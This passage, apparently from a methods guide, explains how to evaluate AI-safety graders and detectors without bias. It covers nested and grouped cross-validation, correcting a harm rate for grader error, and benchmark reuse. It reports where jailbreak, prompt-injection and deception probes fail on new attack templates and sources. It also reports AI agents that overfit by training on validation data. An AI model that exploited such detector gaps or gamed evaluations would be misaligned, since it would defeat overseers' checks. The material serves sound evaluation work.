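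The study mainly tested whether models are less faithful to facts that they have reason to think are false, and the choice of grader affected the result. The penalty for false facts was 0.177 on a five-point scale with DeepSeek as the grader and 0.049 with Kimi K3.

Checks of this kind often use very few labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled samples to improve a grader and 10 to test it. Average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but with only 10 samples, one or two changed verdicts could produce a rise that large.

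Agreement between graders isn't a substitute for human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote the parts of a grading rubric on which five graders disagreed most. On one of three datasets, a collection of article summaries, the graders then agreed more with each other but no more with people.

### A nested design for a grader

To nest grader revision, a developer has to automate it. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes such a procedure for a grader of code changes. In each round, the grader judges about 125 labelled changes. A language model then reads every case where the grader's verdict differs from the label and proposes edits to the grader's prompt. It must pair each new reason to fail a change with a new reason to pass one. The procedure uses a separate validation split to choose which version to keep, and it stops after at most five rounds.

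Suppose a developer has 400 replies that people have labelled as harmful or acceptable. A nested design could work like this:

1. Fix the starting instructions, the model that will revise them, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing the final version.
2. Divide the replies into five outer folds of 80, and set one fold aside.
3. Start a fresh copy of the revising model, with no notes or files from earlier runs. Give it the other 320 replies and let it divide them into one part for finding mistakes and another for choosing between versions.
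4. Freeze the instructions it returns, grade the 80 replies set aside, and count the harmful and acceptable ones flagged.
5. Repeat for the other folds and add up the counts to get the true-positive and false-positive rates.
6. Run the procedure once more on all 400 replies to get the grader to use.

If the developer also wants to choose between several grading models, that choice belongs in step 3. With about 125 replies and five rounds, one run takes roughly 600 grader calls to find mistakes, plus the calls needed to choose a version, so six runs are feasible.

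As with a probe, the result describes the procedure rather than the final grader. The differences in error rate between the five folds roughly indicate how much graders produced this way differ, but with only 80 replies per fold, the rates will also vary a lot by chance.

Nesting also assumes the human labels are correct. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists incorrect labels among the problems that nested cross-validation can't fix.

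### From grader error to the reported harm rate

An evaluation usually reports the share of replies that the grader flags. If *h* is the true share of harmful replies, *t* is the grader's true-positive rate and *f* is its false-positive rate, the expected reported rate is

*r* = *t* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a grader checked 299 replies for sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement with the user. A majority of human annotators flagged 131 of them. The grader flagged all of these and 24 of the other 168, so *t* was 100% and *f* was 14.3%. The measured sycophancy rate was therefore 51.8% with the grader and 43.8% with the human majority.

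The same grader would do much worse on a model that is rarely sycophantic. If the true rate were 5%, we would expect the grader to report 18.6%, because nearly all the replies would be acceptable and it would wrongly flag one in seven of those.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate:

*h* = (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

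For a reported rate of 18.6%, this gives back 5%. But *t* and *f* come from a limited number of human labels, and their uncertainty carries over. With *n* graded replies, *m*₁ labelled harmful replies and *m*₀ labelled acceptable ones, the approximate standard error is

√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *h*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *h*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀) / (*t* − *f*)

Grading more replies shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited graded replies, the sycophancy study's 168 acceptable replies would leave a standard error of 3.0 points, so the estimate of 5% would have a 95% interval from 0% to about 11%. When harm is rare, the last term dominates, so extra human labels are most useful on acceptable replies. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few replies of each kind first, then using the error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

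Selection bias in the grader's error rates also biases the corrected harm rate. Suppose the developer revised the sycophancy grader's instructions on the 168 acceptable replies until its false-positive rate on them was 10%, while its rate on new replies was still 14.3%. The corrected harm rate would be 9.5% instead of 5%. Using the error rates from the outer folds avoids this bias. A fresh set of labels would be even better, because it would measure the final grader's own error rates.

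The correction works even if the share of harmful replies changes, but it assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can't meet this condition. Its grader missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. In the benchmark itself, the grader flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreak attempts. At the reported error rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of responses even if all of them are safe, so the correction gives an impossible harm rate of −42%.

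Selection bias can't explain this, because it would make the published error rates too low. A more likely cause is that the human-labelled responses were harder to judge than typical ones in the benchmark. They came from 15 base prompts and 12 AI systems, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and eight systems. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely on comparisons between systems, which are safer only to the extent that the grader makes similar mistakes on each one.

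### Choices that nobody can rerun

Only steps that can run again from scratch belong inside the loop. People who revise a grader's instructions by hand read the labelled replies. If they start again in the second outer fold, they still remember the replies they studied in the first, including those now set aside. Repeating the revision in each fold would look like nested cross-validation, but the result would be closer to a flat estimate.

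A developer can reset an automated agent between folds by clearing its conversation, notes and files, so that it starts each fold with nothing from the others. This works only if nothing else carries information between folds. For example, a developer who improves the agent's instructions after seeing the outer scores has tuned the procedure on all the data. The developer can avoid this by finalizing the instructions beforehand or by developing them on other examples.

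Some human choices change the labels. Maple and colleagues used 859 human-labelled responses to compare and choose graders, and to find ambiguities in the definition of a violation. A program could repeat the grader comparison in each fold, but repeating the work on the definition would require new annotators to study each fold's responses, rewrite the definition and label the data again.

Other choices are so minor that people may not notice making them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that when researchers use language models to label data, small changes in wording or sampling temperature can alter the conclusions they draw from the labels. A researcher who tries a few settings and abandons them because they dislike the results has run a search, but may have no record of which settings they tried or how they chose between them.

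A team could give each outer fold to a different person who has never seen the data, but five folds and a final version would take six people. It is usually more practical to let people revise the instructions freely on one set of examples, then test the finished grader on labelled replies that none of them has read.

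## What if the test items come in clusters or from a different source?

When we use random folds, we assume that the labelled items are independent draws from the population the classifier will be used on. Nesting doesn't remove this assumption. It keeps the test prompts from influencing any modelling choice, but a test prompt may still be a near-copy of a training prompt, and all the prompts may come from collections that differ a lot from real traffic.

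### One request in many wordings

Suppose a developer writes 50 harmful requests and has a language model reword each one in ten ways, which gives 500 prompts. With five random folds, about seven of the nine other versions of each test prompt are in the training data. A probe can catch the test prompt by recognising its topic, so the score measures how well the probe handles new wordings of requests it was trained on, not new requests.

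Clusters also make error bars too narrow. If each request has *b* wordings, the true standard error is larger than the usual one by a factor of

√(1 + (*b* − 1) × ICC)

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between the results on two wordings of the same request. For 500 independent prompts and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points. With ten wordings per request and an ICC of 0.5, it is 4.2 points, the same as for 91 independent prompts.

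*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a filter for prompt injections, gives both reasons for keeping near-copies together in "lineage groups". The developer in the example would put all wordings of a request in the same fold, in both the inner and outer loops. If only the outer folds kept them together, the inner loop would tend to pick candidates that are good at memorising requests.

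Goehausen and Sousa form such groups automatically by comparing the five-character fragments in each pair of prompts. They compare the scores from ordinary and grouped folds to estimate how much the near-copies raised the scores. The grouping will miss a paraphrase that shares few fragments with the original.

Templates create clusters too. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built most of a dataset of 5,441 prompts by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents and inserting a harmful or harmless instruction. A fine-tuned classifier was 100% accurate on a held-out random tenth of the training pool, but about 70% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. On a second test set, with new documents, new instructions and three new categories of attack, its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for flagging every prompt.

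The near-copies probably explain little of that drop. The classifier still caught every attack in the two main categories it had trained on, even when the documents and instructions were new. Most of its misses were in the new categories. Adding 24 examples from two of these raised performance on a related subset from 66.7% to 96.5%. Random folds hid the weakness because they put every category in both the training and test data.

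It isn't always obvious what the cluster is. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on 12 families of attack. In one family, all 500 prompts made the same underlying request. A detector called MTK, which reads a model's activations, caught 11.4% of them on Llama-2. Lowering the threshold slightly would have caught all 500, while raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

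Tehabsim and colleagues then built 850 prompts, each with a different request in the same attack template. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2, and 0.7%, 1.8% and 99.9% on three other models. The prompts still mostly passed or failed together, so the template seems to matter more than the request. Grouping these prompts by request would give 850 clusters when there may be only one.

### Repeated patients, batches and other hospitals

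Medical researchers have the same problem when one patient gives several samples. In *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*, some people had several recordings, and the first experiments used ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. Recordings from the same person, or from different people at the same site, could therefore be in both the training and test folds. The paper warns that this can make the results look too good.

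Sites matter because of batch effects, which are technical differences between groups of samples caused by equipment, chemicals or location. If one hospital supplies all the patients and another supplies all the healthy controls, a classifier can separate them by recognising the hospital. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, studied milder versions of this problem and found that cross-validation can give strongly biased performance estimates when batches are correlated with the outcome.

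A classifier affected by differences between hospitals can fail at a new one. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes a blood test with a clear batch effect from the hospital of origin, which the researchers couldn't correct without making the classifier worse. They then ran a new study at one hospital, using the same protocol to collect samples from 37 patients and 36 controls. In that study, two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

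De Bin, Herold and Boulesteix (2014), in *Added predictive value of omics data*, explain that a random split can correct for the choices made while building a model, but does not show how the model performs on patients from other places or times. Checking that requires external validation, on patients from elsewhere, or temporal validation, on patients recruited later. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* likewise recommends testing on new batches instead of merging all batches and splitting them at random.

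### Eighteen datasets of prompts

In AI safety, the closest thing to a hospital is a source dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary emails and questions. Fomin trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones and tested them in three ways. For a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

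| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five random folds | 0.996 |
| Official test splits of six datasets | 0.997 |
| Each whole dataset left out in turn | 0.912 |

The official test splits were no harder than the random folds, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation is harder because the probe has never seen any prompts from the source it is tested on. (Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, which left 17 to hold out.)

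The gap appeared on all four models:

| Model | Random folds | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The probes on the two Qwen models look as good as the others when tested with random folds. Performance also varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The Llama probe's accuracy on one mixed dataset fell from 94.5% on the official test split to 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

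The true gaps may be slightly larger. Fomin chose the layer for the Gemma and Qwen probes by their accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those scores come from flat rather than nested cross-validation. This could matter because the Llama probe's accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and token position. About 10% of the prompts, all benign, also had exact copies in another dataset, and those copies stay in the training data when the first dataset is left out.

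### How a probe can learn the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. For these, the dataset determines the label. A probe that has learned to treat anything formatted like an email from the Enron collection as benign will do well in random folds, because the test fold contains more Enron emails, but it may fail on a malicious email.

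Datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source of each prompt. It was right 89.1% of the time using the model's activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

This shows only that a probe could use the dataset's identity. Fomin removed 14 features whose weights depended heavily on particular datasets, and the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. There was also a gap of 12.5 points in accuracy on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where the source alone doesn't give the label. The probes probably also learn patterns that mark attacks within one collection but mean little elsewhere. Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources, and none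 raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Part of the gap may come from shifted scores rather than poor ranking. AUROC requires both classes, so a dataset that is all malicious or all benign doesn't have one. Fomin instead pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets. If a probe scores every prompt in one dataset too high, the pooled AUROC falls even if the probe ranks the prompts within that dataset correctly. Such a shift would still cause errors for a developer who uses one threshold for all traffic.

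### A 5% threshold on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured such shifts. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages. The table gives the results for MTK and for a linear probe whose layer they chose by five-fold cross-validation.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
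|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK: harmless real prompts flagged | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Probe: harmless real prompts flagged | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Probe: attacks caught | 95.4% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Probe: attacks caught after resetting the threshold on real prompts | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |

The small calibration set doesn't explain this. With 200 prompts, chance could plausibly raise a 5% rate to about 9%, but most of the results were well above that. MTK's false-positive rate was also lower when its threshold was set on the same number of ToxicChat prompts. On real conversations from WildChat, the Dolly thresholds gave false-positive rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

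A likely reason is that the benign examples used to build both MTK and the probe included other Dolly prompts. Both detectors scored Dolly prompts lower than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low for real traffic. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also revealed that the detectors caught far fewer attacks than they had seemed to, as the last row shows for the probe.

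Even new templates can make a threshold unreliable. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a classifier that flags an AI agent's replies when they copy too much from earlier text. Xiao set a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies, which came from 24 request templates. If the replies were independent, such a threshold would flag at most about 0.5% of new legitimate replies on average. With 24 new templates and new document formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's.

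The threshold can also fail when the prompts stay the same but the model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that a frozen threshold's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after one model update, while AUROC barely changed.

### Deception probes on new datasets

For deception, the ranking itself can fail to transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. Two involve insider trading, and the third involves sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms.

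| Test dataset | Probe trained on role-playing | Probe trained on the test dataset's own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The scores are AUROCs. Those in the second column come from ordinary five-fold cross-validation within each dataset, so clusters may have raised them. They still suggest that the activations contain the information and that the role-playing probe relies on the wrong part of it.

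Yoo and Skapars tested this by compressing the activations into 100 dimensions and looking for the few that transfer best. A probe fitted only on role-playing data and restricted to about 14 of these dimensions scored 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. They used labelled examples from the target datasets to choose the dimensions, so they treat these scores as an upper limit. When a language model chose the dimensions from descriptions of the role-playing data alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

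### Leaving out whole datasets in both loops

If the classifier will face new sources, the inner loop should also choose candidates by how well they do on new sources, because the best candidate on one source may do poorly on the next. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors of prompt injection on three benchmarks. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.01 between the detectors' rankings on one pair of benchmarks and 0.28 on another pair. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector on one benchmark caught 95.1% of its attacks but only 2.1% of those on another. It had been trained on inputs from the first benchmark.

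Nested leave-one-dataset-out works like this:

1. List the sources. Merge any that share templates, authors or underlying requests.
2. Set one source aside.
3. Leave out each remaining source in turn, fit every candidate on the others, and score the source left out.
4. For each candidate, use the benign scores from step 3 to set a threshold with the desired false-positive rate, giving each source equal weight. Choose the candidate that catches the largest share of harmful cases, averaged over the sources that have any.
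5. Refit that candidate on all the remaining sources, freeze it with its threshold, and count the cases it flags in the source set aside.
6. Repeat for every other source, and report each source's rates separately as well as the average.
7. To get the classifier to use, run steps 3 to 5 on all the sources, without the final count.

AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, but the fraction of cases flagged can still be calculated. That fraction is the false-positive rate if all the cases are benign and the true-positive rate if they are all harmful.

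A probe fitted without sources A and B can be used twice, once to score B when A is set aside and once to score A when B is set aside. With *S* sources and *C* candidates, step 3 therefore takes *S*(*S* − 1)*C*/2 fits rather than *S*(*S* − 1)*C*. For 17 sources and 32 layers, that is 4,352 fits instead of 8,704. The final run of step 3 adds 544, which include all the refits in step 5, and the final classifier adds one more, for a total of 4,897. This is practical for linear probes on saved activations.

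Leaving out whole datasets doesn't help if someone has already used them to choose the features. *Integrated Transcriptomic Analysis Identifies a Ferroptosis-Related Gene Signature* tested a six-gene panel for rheumatoid arthritis by leaving out each of four patient cohorts. The AUROCs were between 0.946 and 1.000, but the researchers had chosen the genes on all four cohorts combined, which is the severe form of selection bias with datasets as the folds. Two of the cohorts also shared patients, so the paper relies on the other two.

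### Seven groups of programs

In *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization*, Higgins and Alvarez (2026) used this design to predict whether a program runs faster on a CPU or a GPU. Their 680 examples came from only 256 programs in seven benchmark suites. Many programs appeared several times with different settings, so random folds put the same code in both training and test data.

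They compared random folds with folds made of whole suites, using seven outer folds and six inner ones. The table gives the best accuracy among their models for each of two brands of graphics chip.

| Method | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cross-validation, random folds, best of five splits | 95.04% | 92.28% |
| Nested cross-validation, random folds | 92.06% | 88.38% |
| Nested cross-validation, whole suites left out | 76.03% | 60.59% |

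Nesting lowered the measured accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and keeping each suite in a single fold lowered it by another 16 to 28. A team that nested everything but used random folds would have corrected only the smaller error.

The type of fold also changed which method came first. On the NVIDIA data, a model built on a language model came first with random folds. When whole suites were left out, its accuracy was 46.62%, and a graph neural network, which works from a diagram of the program's structure, came first instead.

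Even the lowest figures in the table somewhat overstate performance, because Higgins and Alvarez used accuracy on the outer folds to choose some settings, including which inputs to use. The inner loop chose other settings, such as the learning rate.

### When there are only a few groups

The winning network's accuracy on the NVIDIA data had a standard deviation of 17.5 points across the seven suites. If we treat the suites as equal in size and randomly sampled, the standard error of the average is 17.5/√7, or 6.6 points, and the 95% interval is about ±16 points. The average of 60.6% is then compatible with 50% accuracy on new suites. The inner loop compares candidates on only six suites, so its choices will also be unreliable.

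Adding more prompts from each source barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from differences between sources. Fomin reports an AUROC of 0.912 for the Llama probe, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. That interval treats the 105,000 prompts as independent, so it applies to new prompts from the same 17 datasets, not to prompts from a new dataset. The probe's accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% and averaged 80.6%. Treating the datasets as a random sample gives that average a 95% interval of about ±8 points.

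Researchers can build collections with more groups, but the groups may be related. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained lie detectors on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. In 19 of them, the researchers made the transcripts by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. If one of those 19 is held out for testing, the training data still includes 18 made in a similar way, so the score may overestimate how well the detector works on data from elsewhere.

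Leaving out a source can also make the performance estimate too low. If only one source contains a category of attack, leaving it out tests a classifier that has never seen that category, but the final classifier will have trained on it. Akhi's 24 added examples show how much difference this can make.

### A harder question than some users ask

If a company labels a random sample of its own traffic and deploys the classifier on the same traffic, random folds that keep each user's prompts together would be a better test than leaving out whole sources. Leaving out whole sources would be too pessimistic, because it tests how the classifier would do on someone else's traffic. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

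The groups should therefore match whatever will be new when people use the classifier. Leaving out requests tests it on new requests, and leaving out the latest months tests it on later traffic. Leaving out whole categories of attack is a harder test. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests together, instead of one at a time, the share caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

The objection is stronger for harmless prompts than for harmful ones. A company can sample its own harmless traffic and set the threshold on it, which is better than using a threshold from public datasets. But it usually has few real attacks to sample, and attackers have a reason to try something unlike the attacks it has seen. A sensible compromise is to measure the false-positive rate on recent traffic, and the true-positive rate by leaving out whole sources or categories of attack. That true-positive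 rate still reflects only attacks that people have already collected, not attacks designed to evade this classifier.

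## What happens when many teams reuse the same test items?

Nested cross-validation corrects only for the choices it repeats within each outer fold. If a team picks a method because it scored well on a public benchmark, that choice has already used the benchmark's items, and the team's own cross-validation can't correct for it.

### The twenty-first team

Suppose 20 teams each build a grader on their own data and score it once on the same 200 public replies. No team used those replies to make choices about its grader, so each score is an unbiased estimate. Another team then adopts the highest-scoring of the 20 graders and tunes it further with nested cross-validation on the same 200 replies. Every outer fold now contains replies that were already used to select this grader.

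If the graders are equally good, the winner's score has the same bias as the best score among one developer's 20 prompts (5.3 points in the earlier example, or 2.4 with correlated scores). The nested estimate includes this bias. To remove it, the team would have to hide each outer fold from the 20 earlier teams and ask them to start again.

Adaptive reuse occurs when teams repeatedly use the same test items and look at earlier scores to decide what to try next. They use published scores to choose prompts, layers and training datasets as well as methods, copying the ones that did well and dropping the ones that didn't.

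Omics researchers reuse public patient cohorts in the same way. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed the 62 colon samples in 2002, and Boulesteix and Strobl were still using them in 2009. Reusing data makes methods easier to compare and saves the cost of recruiting patients. But a researcher who adopts a classifier because it did well on the colon data, and then cross-validates it on the same data, is in the same position as the twenty-first team.

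Public leaderboards rank models that predict drug properties such as absorption and toxicity. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites an audit of these leaderboards in which a single model reached the top ranks after it was deliberately tuned on the test set.

### How random guesses can score 71%

If *k* candidates exist before anyone sees a score, the largest error among their scores on *n* items grows slowly, roughly as √(log *k*/*n*). If people use earlier scores to build later candidates, it can grow as √(*k*/*n*), which is much faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show this with an attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no questions:

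1. Submit *k* sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the sets kept, and submit the result.

With 200 questions and 200 random submissions, the best single submission would get about 60% right, and the majority vote about 71%. Each set kept in step 2 agrees with the true answers slightly more often than chance, about 52.7% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. On new questions, the vote would be right only half the time.

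Honest teams combine changes that each raised the test score a little. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who does this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then classified cases by a vote of the 500 strongest. Even with 10,000 holdout cases, the measured holdout accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

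Dwork and colleagues point out that checking the correlations by cross-validation wouldn't help, because the analyst would still test the final classifier on the same data. Nested cross-validation would work in this simulation because a program can repeat the feature selection inside each outer fold, but it wouldn't work if the 500 features came from other teams' papers.

### The reusable holdout

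The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is to keep the holdout set behind a program that reveals as little about it as possible. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst, who can see all the training data, submits a classifier.
2. The program calculates its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
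4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so no single holdout case has much effect on the answers. This technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data. In the simulation, a threshold of 4 points prevented almost all the overfitting, though the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to 4 points.

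The formal guarantee requires far more data than the simulation used. By the theorem's constants, an organiser with a budget of one needs about 1.4 million holdout cases to be 95% confident that 100 answers are all within 10 points of the truth. The theorem covers the worst possible analyst, and the simulation suggests that much less data can be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a few hundred prompts.

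### The Ladder and its one-bit version

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which participants submit answers and the organiser keeps the labels secret. The organiser can't use cross-validation because a list of answers can't be retrained. Under the Ladder, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Participants therefore get no feedback on small accidental gains.

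The Ladder's largest error grows at most as the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*, even if participants try to cheat. When Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, publishing every score produced a large bias and using the Ladder produced a small one. They also reran 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition on the website Kaggle. The Ladder ranked them almost as Kaggle had, because there had been little overfitting to correct.

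Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version that never announces a score. It answers each submission with one bit:

1. Fix the maximum number of submissions and of improvements in advance. The experiments allowed 50 submissions and 7 improvements.
2. Score the first model on the validation set, store it as the best so far, and reply "improved".
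3. Score each later model. If it beats the best so far, store it instead and reply "improved". Otherwise reply "not improved".
4. Stop when either limit is reached, and report the best model.

The guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of replies. The validation items can influence the team only through these replies, so two validation sets that produce the same replies lead to the same models. The first reply is always "improved". By the *j*-th improvement, the other *j* − 1 improvements could have come at any of the remaining 49 submissions, which gives at most

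*N*ⱼ = C(49, *j* − 1)

possible models. For the seventh improvement this is about 14 million. With *n* validation items and 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the difference between the validation accuracy and the true accuracy is at most

*ε*ⱼ = √(ln(2*N*ⱼ/*δ*)/(2*n*)), where *δ* = 0.05/7

With 5,000 items, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. It only about doubles, even with fourteen million possible models, because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

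Both versions of the Ladder are weaker when there are many teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a theoretical analysis from 2015, finds that when participants hold several accounts, the number of items sufficient to keep the original Ladder's error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that read each other's papers resemble one participant with many accounts. The methods also require secret labels, because once a benchmark's labels are public, anyone can score as many candidates as they like in private.

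### Reused benchmarks that held up

In practice, reuse has often done much less harm than the theory allows. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the later models had owed their gains to overfitting, those gains should have largely disappeared on the new images. The researchers concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

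Fregonara and colleagues directly measured the effect of tuning on the test set. They trained eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs per design and 30 random settings per run, for a total of 36,000 models. In each run, they picked one setting by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set.

| Benchmark | Test items | Accuracy gained by tuning on the test set (points) | Change in the ranking of eight designs |
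|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | None |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | One neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | One neighbouring pair |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | None |
| RTE (logical implication) | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | None |

The gains are real but mostly smaller than the variation between runs. The two pairs that swapped ranks had differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points. On a separate set of 2,000 images, the CIFAR-10 models chosen on the test set did about as well as those chosen on validation data, so tuning on the test set inflated the score without making the models worse.

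The rankings hold only if everyone tunes on the test set. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one design at a time on the test set but not its rivals, 18 of the 40 designs overtook at least one that had ranked above them. On a public benchmark, some teams probably tune on the test items and others don't.

The experiment also doesn't test adaptive reuse. The 30 settings were chosen at random before anyone saw a score, so the gains are ordinary best-of-*m* bias. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more.

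### Gains that fit in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested an explanation for the mild results. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a model type and a learning rate, which can't contain much information about individual test items.

In one experiment, AI agents based on Claude Opus worked to improve models on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Each agent could submit models and see their validation scores, but not the validation examples. Whenever an agent found a new best model, a second agent described the method in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, which had only this description and the training data, then tried to reproduce the result. The third agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Without a description, it did only about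 as well as the first agent's first attempt.

On all eight tasks, the agents did as well with the one-bit Ladder as with full scores, or slightly better.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. The agents had trained on the validation examples. For some tasks, the researchers had also made overfitting easier, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and adding wrong labels.

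Asking a fresh agent to reproduce a result from a short description could be a useful check for overfitting. None of the 38 inflated results could be reproduced this way, even with a 128-token description, but the test also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. The inflated results were extreme cases, and subtler overfitting may be harder to detect.

The stress test is closer to a public benchmark, where anyone can train on the items and labels, so it doesn't show what happens when an honest agent sees only scores. Some safety methods may also be hard to describe briefly. A grader's instructions can run to several pages and include exceptions that the developer added after reading particular mistakes. Information about the test items would accumulate in those exceptions.

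### What 200 items can support

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with thousands of items, but safety teams often have a few hundred. The one-bit Ladder's guarantee becomes much weaker at that size:

| Validation items | Margin for the first model (points) | Margin for the seventh improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.9 | 23.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
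| 20,000 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

With 200 items, a reported accuracy of 90% after seven improvements guarantees only that the true accuracy is above about 66%. The guarantee for short descriptions is weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description has a margin of about 20 points at 5,000 items and 98 points at 200, which is too wide to guarantee anything. Bertran and colleagues say this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

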